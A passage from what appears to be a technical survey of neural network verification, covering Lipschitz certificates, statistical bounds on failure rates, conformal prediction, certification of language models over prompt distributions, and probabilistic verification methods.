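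Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence everywhere passes vacuously. Dividing all the scores by ten would produce such a network without changing any prediction. Some of the easy proofs also need scrutiny. The network for Adult, a census dataset, passed at confidence values above 0.5 in under a minute. A two-class network is always at least 50% confident, so if the proof holds down to 0.5, the path argument implies that the network predicts the same class throughout each connected part of its domain. Its accuracy was 77%, close to the roughly 75% it would get by always predicting the more common class.

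*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) again bounds the change in one score. Its tool, SABRE, first runs RaVeN and then splits the problem into cases by the sign of the difference between a neuron's two copies.

| Networks | Neurons | Time limit | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 7 minutes | 230 | 42 | 67 |
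| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 10 minutes | 156 | 31 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 10 minutes | 156 | 23 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 30–120 minutes | 158 | 10 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 30–120 minutes | 117 | 9 | 33 |

Together the two solved 319 of the 817 problems, or 39%. Splitting instead on individual neurons added only 12 ACAS Xu problems at best, but did better than SABRE on CIFAR-10 when the two inputs were very close. SABRE is incomplete because knowing the sign of a difference doesn't make either ReLU linear.

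These networks are larger than VHAGaR's, but the paper uses "global" much more narrowly for images. Both inputs must lie in a ball of radius at most 12/256 around one seed image. Only the ACAS Xu problems cover ranges in which the system is meant to operate.

### Lipschitz certificates

A Lipschitz constant replaces the comparison of all pairs of inputs with a single number. If the margin satisfies $|m(x) - m(x')| \le L\|x - x'\|$ throughout the domain, the predicted class cannot change within a distance $|m(x)|/L$ of $x$.

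The simplest way to find a valid $L$ is to multiply the layers' constants. In the maximum norm, a linear layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, and ReLU's constant is 1. Both linear layers of the two-input network have a constant of 2, if the last layer includes the subtraction of the scores. The product is 4, which certifies a radius of $1.5/4 = 0.375$ at $(0.5, 0.5)$. Interval propagation gave the same radius because it too treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as unrelated.

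The true Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest slope of the margin, which in the maximum norm is the largest sum of the absolute partial derivatives. The gradients on the four triangles are $(1,1)$, $(0,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(-1,1)$, so $L = 2$. The certified radius is therefore 0.75, which is the exact distance to the nearest failure.

Even the true constant can be loose in parts of the domain. In the Euclidean example, the network is flat around $(-0.5, 0)$, but $L$ must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere in the square.

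The formula for the safe radius also depends on which function the constant describes. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states its theorem for a constant $K$ that limits how fast the whole list of scores can change. In the maximum norm, one score can fall by $K$ times the distance while another rises by as much, so the safe radius is $m/(2K)$. The scores of the two-input network have $K = 2$, which again gives a safe radius of 0.375.

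Xu and Sivaranjani, in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, note that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard and that the standard semidefinite estimates scale poorly. They split the estimate into small problems and solve them in sequence, so computation grows only linearly with the network's depth. Restricting the estimate to a small input region tightens it, but the constant holds only in that region.

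Multiplying layer constants gives a poor bound for an ordinary deep network. If each of twenty layers makes the product twice as large as it should be, the final constant is about a million times too large. Designers therefore build networks whose layers each have a constant of at most 1. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) explains that the product is then a useful bound. The paper excludes networks with attention, the main component of transformers, because standard attention layers have no finite constant.

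*LipNeXt* uses orthogonal matrices, which preserve Euclidean length, and replaces convolutions with shifts of the image. Its largest ImageNet models have one to two billion parameters, and its certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1 is up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks. Lipschitz networks can be much larger than the ones VHAGaR analyses because their construction guarantees the bound, so no solver has to search for pairs.

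Leino, Wang and Fredrikson also use the constant during training. For each input, their network gives $\bot$ the highest score that any rival class could reach, relative to the predicted class, within the chosen radius. The network therefore abstains exactly when it cannot certify its answer. Training treats $\bot$ as always wrong, which encourages wider gaps and smaller constants.

Leino and colleagues prove that a single constant for the whole domain can certify as many points as constants computed separately around each input. If a model classifies a set of points robustly using local constants, then some model, not necessarily the same one, does so using a global constant. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a model.

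### Domains with few dimensions

Certifying a whole domain is most practical for networks with only a few inputs, because a verifier can then split the domain into small boxes. Most neurons are stable inside a small box, so even simple bounds are tight. Cutting each of five input ranges into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, but cutting the range of each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image into ten parts gives $10^{784}$.

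ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the standard example. Its 45 networks replace a large table of advice. Each takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network has six layers of 50 ReLU neurons and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) cites ACAS Xu as an example of a specification over physical variables instead of perturbed images. One such specification requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. It defines correctness over a range of flight states and needs no test inputs.

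In the 2026 verification competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN settled every ACAS Xu instance when given less than two minutes for each. RaVeN and SABRE solved 109 of their 230 problems about pairs of inputs when given seven minutes. The comparison is rough because the properties and tools differ, but properties of pairs appear to be much harder to verify, even for networks with only five input variables.

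Neural safety certificates are another example. A Lyapunov function assigns each state of a controlled system a number that is zero at the target state, is positive everywhere else, and decreases with every step. If all three conditions hold throughout a region that the system cannot leave, the system must approach the target. A network can represent such a function. A verifier must then check the conditions at every state in the region, usually excluding a small neighbourhood of the target, where both sides of each inequality approach zero.

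The verified examples typically have two to six state variables. A pendulum has two, its angle and angular speed, and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane has six. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the control problems that Clip-and-Verify sped up also involved Lyapunov functions. A high average success rate is a poor substitute for a proof here, because the system's own motion may take it into the few states where the conditions fail.

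### Whether the guarantee covers too much

The main objection to whole-domain guarantees for image classifiers is that most of the domain is noise, where instability doesn't matter. According to *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, the property could in theory be restricted to meaningful inputs, but this would require a formal description of them, which generally doesn't exist. Certifying the whole domain is a safe substitute because it includes them. It also requires no assumption about the input distribution, so the guarantee still holds if the inputs change after deployment.

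The reply is right about what the proof needs, but VHAGaR's own results show that the substitute can leave digits that may well be robust without a guarantee. On the 550-neuron MNIST network at radius 0.1, the highest gap at which a search of 70,000 dataset images found a change of class was 18% of the maximum. Over all inputs, the highest such gap is at least 49%. Inputs unlike the dataset images raise the threshold above the network's gap on every digit, so no digit gets a guarantee.

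Abstention handles this better because, as Boetius and Leue point out, the $\bot$ output lets a network be unstable on noise without violating the property. A Lipschitz certificate has a similar advantage, since each digit's radius depends on its own gap and the constant $L$, not on the gaps for noise images.

The objection is also weak where every point in the domain could occur, as with flight states, or where the property is reasonable even for strange inputs. Boetius and Leue formalise one such property, monotonicity. For example, the margin in the two-input network never falls as $x_2$ rises, because its slope in that direction is 1, 0, 2 or 1, depending on the triangle.

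A whole-domain proof needs no input distribution, but its practical value depends on how the inputs are distributed. With a threshold of 0.2, the two-input network abstains on 11.25% of uniformly drawn inputs. If every input fell close to the line $x_2 = -1/4$ in the right-hand triangle, the network would still satisfy the property but would almost always abstain.

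## Bounding the failure rate over a distribution by sampling

Bounding a failure rate requires an assumption about which inputs occur, whereas a proof over the whole domain does not. Once the user has specified a distribution, they can draw inputs from it, count how often the network succeeds and infer a lower bound on its success probability. Wang and Tsiotras note that such methods apply to arbitrary networks, since they only have to run the network on each draw. The bound holds with a stated confidence, and only if the draws come from the specified distribution.

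### Where the distribution comes from

Most papers treat a test set as independent draws from some population. The user then doesn't have to describe the population, but it is unclear what the population is. Mu and Lim note that MNIST is, strictly, a sample of digits written by American employees and high-school students. A bound computed from it covers only those writers. The size of the test set also limits the number of draws.

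If a formula defines the input distribution, as with the uniform distribution on the square in the running example, the user can draw as many independent samples as they want. But few real inputs follow a simple formula. Using one may be reasonable for the flight states of an aircraft, but not for photographs.

Generative models, such as an image generator or a program that composes questions, produce unlimited samples that look realistic. The bound covers only what the generator produces, so if it never produces a road in snow, the bound doesn't cover snow. The generator must also supply the correct answer for each input. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which certifies programs by a mixture of proof and sampling, points out that when the distribution is estimated from data, the guarantee must also account for the error in that estimate, but leaves this to future work.

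### Draw, count and bound

The user first fixes the weights, the distribution, the definition of success, the number of draws $n$ and the permitted error probability $\psi$. Success can mean a correct answer, or a proof that the network is correct on the whole ball around the input. The user then draws $n$ fresh inputs and counts the successes, $k$. If the verifier runs out of time on an input, that input counts as a failure, which can only lower the bound.

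For a lower bound alone, the Hoeffding formula from the first section can use $1/\psi$ in place of $2/\psi$, which raises the result slightly:

$$p \;\ge\; \frac{k}{n} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\psi)}{2n}},$$

where $p$ is the true success probability.

The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the exact binomial distribution instead. It is the value $p_L$ at which $k$ or more successes would have probability exactly $\psi$:

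$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p_L^{\,i}\,(1-p_L)^{n-i} = \psi.$$

If the true $p$ were below $p_L$, a count this high would be less likely than $\psi$. The procedure therefore returns a bound above the true $p$ with probability at most $\psi$.

| Draws | Successes | Confidence | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 99% | 58.5% | 58.8% |
| 1,000 | 789 | 99% | 74.1% | 75.7% |
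| 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 95% | 99.93% | 99.9999% |

In the first row, a verifier has certified 6,000 of 10,000 test images, so the network is robustly correct on at least 58.5% of the population the test set was drawn from. The second row is the earlier example of 1,000 draws for the two-input network, whose true success probability is 78.9%.

The third row concerns rare failures, where the two bounds differ most. If the failure rate were $u$, all $n$ draws would succeed with probability $(1-u)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $u \approx 3/n$, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million draws without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. Hoeffding's correction does not shrink when failures are rare, so showing the same rate with it would take about 1.5 trillion draws, even with no failures. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* arrives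 at the same $3/n$ for a target of one in a billion, which takes 3 billion draws. Testing ten thousand images without a failure shows only that the rate is below 0.03%.

As with smoothing, raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra samples. When no failures are observed, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence takes only 2.3 times as many samples, whereas certifying a tenfold smaller bound on the failure rate takes ten times as many.

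Proving part of the domain correct also reduces the number of draws needed. If a proof covers everything except a region of probability $w$, the user can sample only inside that region, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates that this cuts the number by a factor of $1/w$. In the two-input network, every failure lies at or below $x_2 = -1/4$, so a proof can cover the upper 62.5% of the square. A typical run of 1,000 draws from the rest has 438 successes, and the Clopper–Pearson bound for the whole square rises from 0.757 to 0.775.

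Both formulas assume that the user chose $n$ in advance. Someone who keeps drawing samples until the bound is good enough has many chances to stop on a lucky sample, so the real error probability exceeds $\psi$. The tool in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* therefore uses an "anytime-valid" bound, which is wider but holds at every stopping point simultaneously.

### Proving each ball, or sampling inside it

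For robustness, the user can draw inputs and have a verifier try to prove robustness over the whole ball around each one. This gives a bound of form (e), as in the first section. The user can instead sample at two levels, drawing inputs and then random perturbations of each. Two-level sampling is much faster and works on any network, but it measures only how often random perturbations cause errors, and an attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random.

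The difference is visible even for the two-input network with $\epsilon = 1/4$. If we draw an input uniformly from the square and then a point uniformly from its ball, the network is right at that point with probability 0.790, almost the same as its plain accuracy of 0.789. The probability that it is right at every point in the ball is only 0.633.

In high dimension, random sampling can almost always miss perturbations that an attacker finds easily. Suppose the margin is a linear function that gives all 784 pixels of an image equal weight, and that shifting every pixel by $\epsilon/2$ in the harmful direction is just enough to change the class. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to $\epsilon$ succeeds easily, but a random perturbation succeeds only if its average shift in that direction reaches $\epsilon/2$. By Hoeffding's inequality (and ignoring the limits on pixel values), this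 has probability at most $e^{-98}$, or less than one in $10^{42}$, so no feasible number of random perturbations would reveal the problem.

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* compares VHAGaR, on robustness over the whole input domain, with methods that sample inputs and test the robustness of each. Each method gives a lower limit on the confidence a prediction needs to be safe from perturbation. On average, VHAGaR's limits were 9.2 times those from sampled dataset images and 25.6 times those from random inputs, because the samples did not include the most confident predictions that a perturbation can overturn.

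### Tower robustness

Mu and Lim make the average over random perturbations their definition of robustness. Tower robustness is the probability that the network is right at a random point of the ball around a random input:

$$\mathrm{TR} = P\big(\text{the class at } X' \text{ is } Y\big), \qquad X' \text{ random in } B_\epsilon(X).$$

Tower robustness is named after the tower law of probability, which implies that it equals the share of each input's ball that the network gets right, averaged over inputs. The two-input network has a tower robustness of 0.790, the figure given above.

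To bound it, they test each image separately. An image passes if an exact binomial test rejects, at significance level $\alpha$, the hypothesis that the network errs on more than a share $\kappa$ of the ball. With $\kappa = \alpha = 0.1$, their default, 22 random perturbations without an error are enough to pass. With both at 0.01 it takes 459. If $q$ is the probability that a random image passes, their lower bound is

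$$\mathrm{TR} > (1-\kappa)\,\frac{q-\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

At the default settings this can't exceed 73.6%, even if every image passes. Smaller values of $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ raise the maximum. Mu and Lim consider this an advantage because in older measures a looser tolerance inflates the score. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, their best network had a bound above 90.6%, and a network with ordinary adversarial training came second with slightly over 80%.

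A shorter argument gives a better formula. Let $r$ be the share of images whose true error rate is at most $\kappa$. Other images pass with probability at most $\alpha$, so $q \le r + \alpha(1-r)$, which gives $r \ge (q-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$. This raises the default ceiling from 73.6% to 90%. The same correction applies when success on an input means obtaining a smoothing certificate that has its own error probability. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the correction lowers a bound of 58.5% by less than 0.1 percentage points.

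Mu and Lim estimate $q$ by the share of the 10,000 test images that pass. A bound for new images must also subtract the sampling error of that share, about 1.5 points at 99% confidence.

Mu and Lim defend the average by arguing that excluding every adversarial example is too strict a requirement, which networks meet on few inputs, and that the expected number of errors is what matters in practice. That is right for sensor noise and other unintentional disturbances, but the average doesn't help against an attacker, who needs only one misclassified point in the ball. Mu and Lim also prove that the share of inputs with a deterministic certificate is, in expectation, a lower bound on tower robustness. However, tower robustness can be 90% even if no input has every point in its ball classified correctly.

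### Conformal prediction

The bounds so far apply to a property the user fixes in advance. Conformal prediction instead finds a threshold that new inputs will probably satisfy. *PCA-DDReach* (2025), which applies it to systems that evolve over time, describes the core of the method as sorting a sample of numbers and showing that one of them bounds a chosen quantile.

The user draws $m$ calibration inputs and gives each a score that is high when the network behaves badly, for example minus the margin. After sorting the scores, the user takes the $\ell$-th smallest as the threshold, with $\ell$ chosen beforehand. A new input from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its score is at most the threshold with probability at least

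$$\frac{\ell}{m+1}.$$

For the two-input network, take $m = 999$ and $\ell = 750$. The threshold typically corresponds to a margin of about 0.13, so a new input has at least that margin, and is therefore classified correctly, with probability at least 75%. This probability averages over both the calibration draws and the new input, so the true rate for one particular set of 999 draws may be a little below 75%. With 99% confidence, the rate for the set actually drawn is at least about 71.7%, by the same calculation as in the Clopper–Pearson bound.

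Network verification usually aims to find a box that contains the network's outputs. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) explains the basic version, which uses one set of sampled inputs to build a provisional description of the outputs and a separate calibration set to determine how large the box must be. If the whole box lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, the network is right on a new draw with the stated probability. The conformal mode that NNV used in the competition of Kaulen and colleagues is a method of this kind.

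The draws here usually come from a single perturbation ball, so the guarantee has the same weakness as others based on random perturbations. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out more generally that a conformal set contains a future sample with the prescribed probability but need not be close to the set of all possible outputs. Conformal prediction requires only that the draws be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. This is weaker than assuming independent draws from one distribution, which are always exchangeable.

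### Language models and distributions of prompts

Verifiers for fixed input sets lose too much precision on large language models, and the developers of many such models don't release the weights. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that statistical bounds from queries alone are therefore the strongest guarantees attainable for deployed systems. Attackers can always find some prompt that produces a bad answer, so it is more useful to ask how often bad answers occur over a stated distribution of prompts.

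LLMCert-C, first released as QuaCer-C, is one of the earliest such certifiers. *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) uses it to test reading comprehension. The prompts come from a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by labelled relations. The program picks a random path through the graph, turns it into a question about the last entity, and adds paragraphs about the entities on the way. A medical question might ask which drug treats one disease but is dangerous for people with another. For a harder distribution, the program also shuffles the paragraphs and adds distracting ones. Each certificate uses 250 prompts and a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. The published version of the paper is *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026).

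The results below are averages over 50 distributions built from Wikidata, a general-knowledge graph. They concern models from 2024, long since superseded.

| Model | Score on a fixed test | Bounds, plain prompts | Bounds, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% | 80–89% | 64–75% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 80–89% | 62–74% |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 63% | 54–66% | 33–45% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 38% | 30–41% | 22–33% |

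Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that fixed tests inflate performance. But the fixed-test scores lie inside the bounds for plain prompts, and fall outside only when the distribution contains distractors, which the fixed test leaves out. The change of distribution explains the difference, and an ordinary test with distractors would have shown it too. The certified probability also depends on smaller choices, such as how path lengths are weighted. The program draws a length uniformly and then a path of that length, because short paths would otherwise dominate.

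*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMCert-B, which samples pairs of prompts that differ only in a demographic group, such as "he" and "she", and adds a random prefix to both. The prefix may be a string of random tokens, a blend of known jailbreaks (texts written to get round a model's safety training), or a jailbreak with noise added to its internal representation. A sample counts as a success if an automatic detector finds no bias in the pair of answers.

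With the unmodified jailbreak as prefix, GPT-4 gave unbiased answers 99.9% of the time on one dataset. With random blends as prefixes, the lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unbiased answer averaged 80% and 96% for GPT-4, and 22% and 42% for the small model Mistral 7B. Results for a single attack prompt can therefore be a poor predictor of results for similar prompts.

Each of these certificates rests on only 50 draws. Even if all 50 succeed, the lower end of a 95% interval is $0.025^{1/50} \approx 0.93$. Many of the reported intervals are 93% to 100%, the best result the procedure can give, which can't distinguish a model that is biased in 5% of cases from one that never is. The certificate also bounds only how often the detector judges responses unbiased, and the detector agreed with human judges in 76% of cases. If the same rate of disagreement held on the certified prompts,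 a bound of 93% would guarantee only 69% by human judgement. Refusals also count as unbiased, and some of the high scores come from models that declined to answer.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) later extended the distributions to whole conversations in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, drawing each conversation as a random walk on a graph of related questions. For the worst model, they certified that at least 70% of conversations under one distribution lead to a catastrophic response. Bounding the failure rate over whole conversations avoids combining bounds on single turns, which gives a weaker guarantee with each added turn. If each turn is safe with probability at least 99% given the turns before it, a 20-turn conversation is only guaranteed to be safe with probability about 82%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026)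 tries to slow this exponential decline by grouping turns into types of conversation and bounding the transitions between types.

Lumos is a programming language for writing such specifications. Its constructs draw samples independently, whereas earlier certifiers had to rely on their own scripts to ensure independence. Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to find that Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, gave safe driving advice at most 10% of the time for right turns in rain.

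These examples mostly prove that a model is bad, which takes few draws when failures are common. Rare harms are harder to demonstrate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if none of $n$ sampled answers is harmful, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the probability of harm is zero. The sample therefore can't show that the model ever does harm, though the upper bound of about $3/n$ is still informative.

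*BEAVER* (2025) replaces the sampling of answers to a single prompt with a proof. It computes sound lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's answer satisfies a condition, and these bounds account for the improbable answers that sampling seldom produces. Lumos can draw prompts at random and use BEAVER to bound this probability for each one, which is similar to drawing images at random and certifying the ball around each one. In this way, Chaudhary and colleagues showed with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24% chance of revealing a private email address under a distribution of adversarial prompts.

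### PAC-Bayes bounds

All the bounds above concern one finished network and need data that played no part in its training. PAC-Bayes bounds concern a learning procedure and can use the training data itself. The user chooses a probability distribution $P$ over weights before seeing the data, and training produces another distribution, $Q$. With probability at least $1-\psi$ over the $n$ training examples, every possible $Q$ satisfies

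$$\text{true error of } Q \;\le\; \text{training error of } Q + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\psi)}{2n}}.$$

The error of $Q$ is the average error of networks with weights drawn from $Q$, and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures how far training has moved $Q$ from $P$. The inequality holds for all $Q$ simultaneously, so it still holds when the procedure chooses $Q$ by looking at the same examples.

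The bound therefore needs no separate test set, which helps when labelled data is scarce. But it applies to a randomly drawn network rather than one fixed set of weights, and the divergence is often large. With 60,000 training images, a divergence of 5,000 and $\psi = 0.01$, the square root adds 20 percentage points to the error. If the divergence exceeds about 120,000, the bound is vacuous. Holding back 10,000 images and applying Hoeffding's inequality adds 1.5 points, so this is usually the better way to certify one particular network when there is enough data for a test set.

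### Reused and dependent draws

A test set stops being a fresh sample once its results have influenced the network. If a developer trains 100 networks independently of the test set and keeps the one with the highest test score, the bound remains valid with $\psi/100$ for each network, which raises the correction for 10,000 images from 1.5 to 2.1 points. Repeated tuning needs a larger correction because each network depends on earlier test results. If the developer makes 100 changes in turn and keeps or rejects each one based on its test score, the process can end in any of $2^{100}$ networks. Allowing for all of them raises the correction to 6.1 points, but no correction helps if the developer trained on the test images.

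This problem is especially serious for language models because their training data may include published benchmarks. Drawing fresh prompts after the weights are final avoids it. The training data may still include the Wikipedia articles the prompts are based on, but this doesn't invalidate the bound, since new draws from the distribution will use the same articles.

Dependence between draws has a larger effect than most users expect. Suppose a network succeeds on 60% of 10,000 video frames, with 100 frames from each of 100 car journeys. Frames from the same journey resemble each other, so the user should average the successes within each journey and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the 100 averages. This subtracts 15 points from the observed success rate and gives a lower bound of 44.8%, compared with 58.5% if the frames were treated as independent.

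A bound on the failure rate over a distribution of prompts depends on how many prompts were sampled, not on how many random samples were used to certify each one. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies 50 harmful prompts by smoothing, using a million random samples for each, which took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. As with other smoothing certificates, the stated confidence (here 99%) applies to each prompt separately. The sample size for a claim about harmful prompts in general is therefore 50. Even if the 50 prompts were drawn at random and all were certified, the lower bound on the success rate over new prompts would be 94% at 95% confidence.

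### Inputs that change after deployment

Every bound in this section holds only for the distribution the samples were drawn from. If deployed inputs follow a different distribution, the bound can fail completely, as it would for the two-input network if all its inputs came from near $(1, -1)$.

A user who can bound how much the distribution changes can still get a guarantee. If no set of inputs becomes more than $c$ times as probable as before, a failure rate of at most $u$ rises to at most $cu$. Moving from the uniform distribution on the square to the uniform distribution on its lower half doubles the probability of every set there, so $c = 2$. The bound on the failure rate rises from 27/128 to 27/64, which equals the true rate in the lower half.

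Another measure is the total variation distance $t$, the largest change in the probability of any set. The failure rate rises by at most $t$. In the same example $t = 1/2$, which gives a much weaker bound of 0.71. The difference between the two bounds is greatest when failures are rare. If a network has a certified failure rate of one in a million, a shift with $c = 10$ raises it to at most one in 100,000, but a shift with $t = 0.01$ could raise it to slightly over 1%, which would lose nearly all the benefit of the 3 million draws.

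Robustness certificates cover a third kind of change, in which inputs move without changing their correct class. If the network correctly classifies every point within $\epsilon$ of an input, for at least a share $\eta$ of inputs, its accuracy stays at least $\eta$ as long as no input moves further than $\epsilon$. For the two-input network with $\epsilon = 1/4$, this guarantees an accuracy of at least 63.3%. If the inputs move by at most $\rho$ on average, at most a share $\rho/\epsilon$ of them can move further than $\epsilon$, so accuracy is at least $\eta - \rho/\epsilon$.

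The user has to justify the value of $c$, $t$ or $\rho$, and data collected before deployment can't establish it. But the user can check the current failure rate with fresh labelled inputs from the deployed system. If 300 independent inputs produce no failures, the user can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 1% while the inputs were being collected.

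## Computing a bound over a distribution without sampling

A sampled bound on a failure rate holds only with a stated confidence, and showing that failures are very rare takes an enormous number of draws. If the input distribution has a known formula, a verifier can instead calculate how much probability falls where the network is right. The task is to find numbers $\ell$ and $u$ that satisfy

$$\ell \le P(m(X) > 0) \le u$$

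with certainty. A distributional bound with threshold $\eta$ is then true if $\ell \ge \eta$ and false if $u < \eta$. If $\eta$ lies between the two numbers, the verifier has to tighten them.

### From finding one failure to counting them all

An ordinary verifier can stop at the first counterexample, but a failure probability depends on how much of the input space fails. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) study the problem of counting how many inputs in a finite grid violate a given condition for a given network. Dividing this count by the total number of inputs in the grid gives the failure probability under a uniform distribution over the grid.

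Marzari and colleagues prove that this problem is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, where each solution is quick to check, and a #P-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Finding a single counterexample is only NP-complete. Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. For example, for logical formulas with two variables per clause, a fast method finds a solution if one exists, but counting the solutions is #P-complete.

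The encoding of logical formulas described earlier shows the connection. Let the margin be 1/2 minus the number of false clauses, so that it is positive exactly when every clause is true. If each of the $n$ inputs is 0 or 1 with equal probability, then

$$P(m(X) > 0) = \frac{\text{number of solutions}}{2^n}.$$

Anyone who could compute this probability exactly could therefore count the solutions.

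This hardness applies only to exact answers. For any network, 1,000 random draws estimate the probability to within about five percentage points with 99% confidence. The methods below use extra computation to produce bounds that hold with certainty.

### Integrating over one linear bound

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, reuse the linear bounds that methods such as CROWN already compute. If $m(x) \ge a \cdot x + c$ for every input that can occur, then

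$$P(m(X) > 0) \ge P(a \cdot X + c > 0).$$

The right-hand side depends only on a single number, $a \cdot X + c$, whose distribution is often easy to find. If $X$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the probability is $\Phi\big((a \cdot \mu + c)/\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma a}\big)$.

For the two-input network on the whole square, both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ range from $-2$ to 2. With the steepest lower line for $h_1$, bound propagation gives

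$$m \ge 0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5.$$

This lower bound falls to $-2.5$ in one corner, so it cannot certify the whole square. But it is positive above the line from $(-1, 2/3)$ to $(1, 0)$, a region that covers a third of the square, so the network is right with probability at least 1/3. The corresponding upper bound, $m \le -0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 + 1.5$, is negative on a triangle of area 1/6, or 1/24 of the square. The network therefore fails with probability at least 1/24, which gives $u \approx 0.958$.

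With hundreds of inputs, the exact distribution of $a \cdot X$ can be hard to compute even if the inputs are independent. For independent noise that is symmetric around $x_0$ and changes each input by at most $\epsilon$, Weng and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality instead:

$$P(m(X) > 0) \ge 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{(a \cdot x_0 + c)^2}{2\epsilon^2\|a\|_2^2}\right) \quad \text{if } a \cdot x_0 + c \ge 0.$$

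If the linear bound is negative at $x_0$, the formula gives 0. This happens for the two-input network, where the linear bound is $-0.5$ at the centre of the square.

The formula can certify larger radii than a worst-case proof because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel. An attacker can lower $a \cdot x$ by $\epsilon\|a\|_1$, which is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For the linear bound to be positive with probability 99.99%, it only needs to exceed $4.3\,\epsilon\|a\|_2$ at $x_0$. With 784 equal weights, this threshold is less than a sixth of the reduction an attacker can cause.

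On an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, accepting a probability of 99.99% raised the average certified radius from 0.032 to 0.056. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the radius rose only from 0.00189 to 0.00209. Lowering the required probability to 5% raised the MNIST radius only slightly more, to 0.058. At that point the linear bound is close to zero even at the unperturbed image, so its looseness limits the radius more than the noise does. The 99.99% corresponds to $\eta$, with the probability taken over random noise around one image, although Weng and colleagues call it a confidence level.

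Their treatment of normal noise also has a gap, because the linear bounds hold only inside the ball and normal noise can leave it. To limit this, they set the standard deviation to at most a third of the radius, citing the rule that 99.7% of a normal distribution lies within three standard deviations. But that rule applies to each pixel separately. If 784 pixels have independent noise with the largest allowed standard deviation, they all stay within their limits only 12% of the time. Keeping the whole image inside the ball 99.7% of the time would require a standard deviation of about a fifth of the radius, and a sound bound would still have to subtract the remaining 0.3%.

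### Proving a set that holds most of the probability

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, first choose a set of inputs with probability at least $p$ and then try to prove that the network is safe on all of it. If the proof succeeds, the network is safe with probability at least $p$. Their sets are ellipsoids,

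$$(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) \le r^2,$$

where $r^2$ is the $p$-quantile of the chi-squared distribution if the inputs are normal. If only the mean and covariance are known, Chebyshev's inequality allows $r^2 = n/(1-p)$. The method can therefore work without a formula for the distribution, and it handles correlated inputs. A semidefinite relaxation, of the kind used for ordinary certificates, then bounds the outputs on the ellipsoid.

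A single failing input in the ellipsoid makes the proof fail. For the two-input network, the largest safe disc around the origin has radius 0.354 and covers 9.8% of the square, so even a perfect verifier using such a disc could prove no more than 9.8%. Chebyshev's inequality gives a vacuous bound here.

In high dimension, the ellipsoid also has to be very large. For independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on 784 pixels, a ball that holds 95% of the probability has radius $29\sigma$. If the margin were linear, a decision boundary $1.6\sigma$ from the centre would be far enough for the margin to be positive with probability 95%, but the set-based proof would require the boundary to be almost eighteen times as far away.

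Fazlyab and colleagues tested networks with two inputs and up to 50 hidden neurons. When Wang and Tsiotras later tried the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it ran out of memory on every problem. On the five-input ACAS Xu networks, it reached the 120-second limit every time.

### Splitting the input space into boxes

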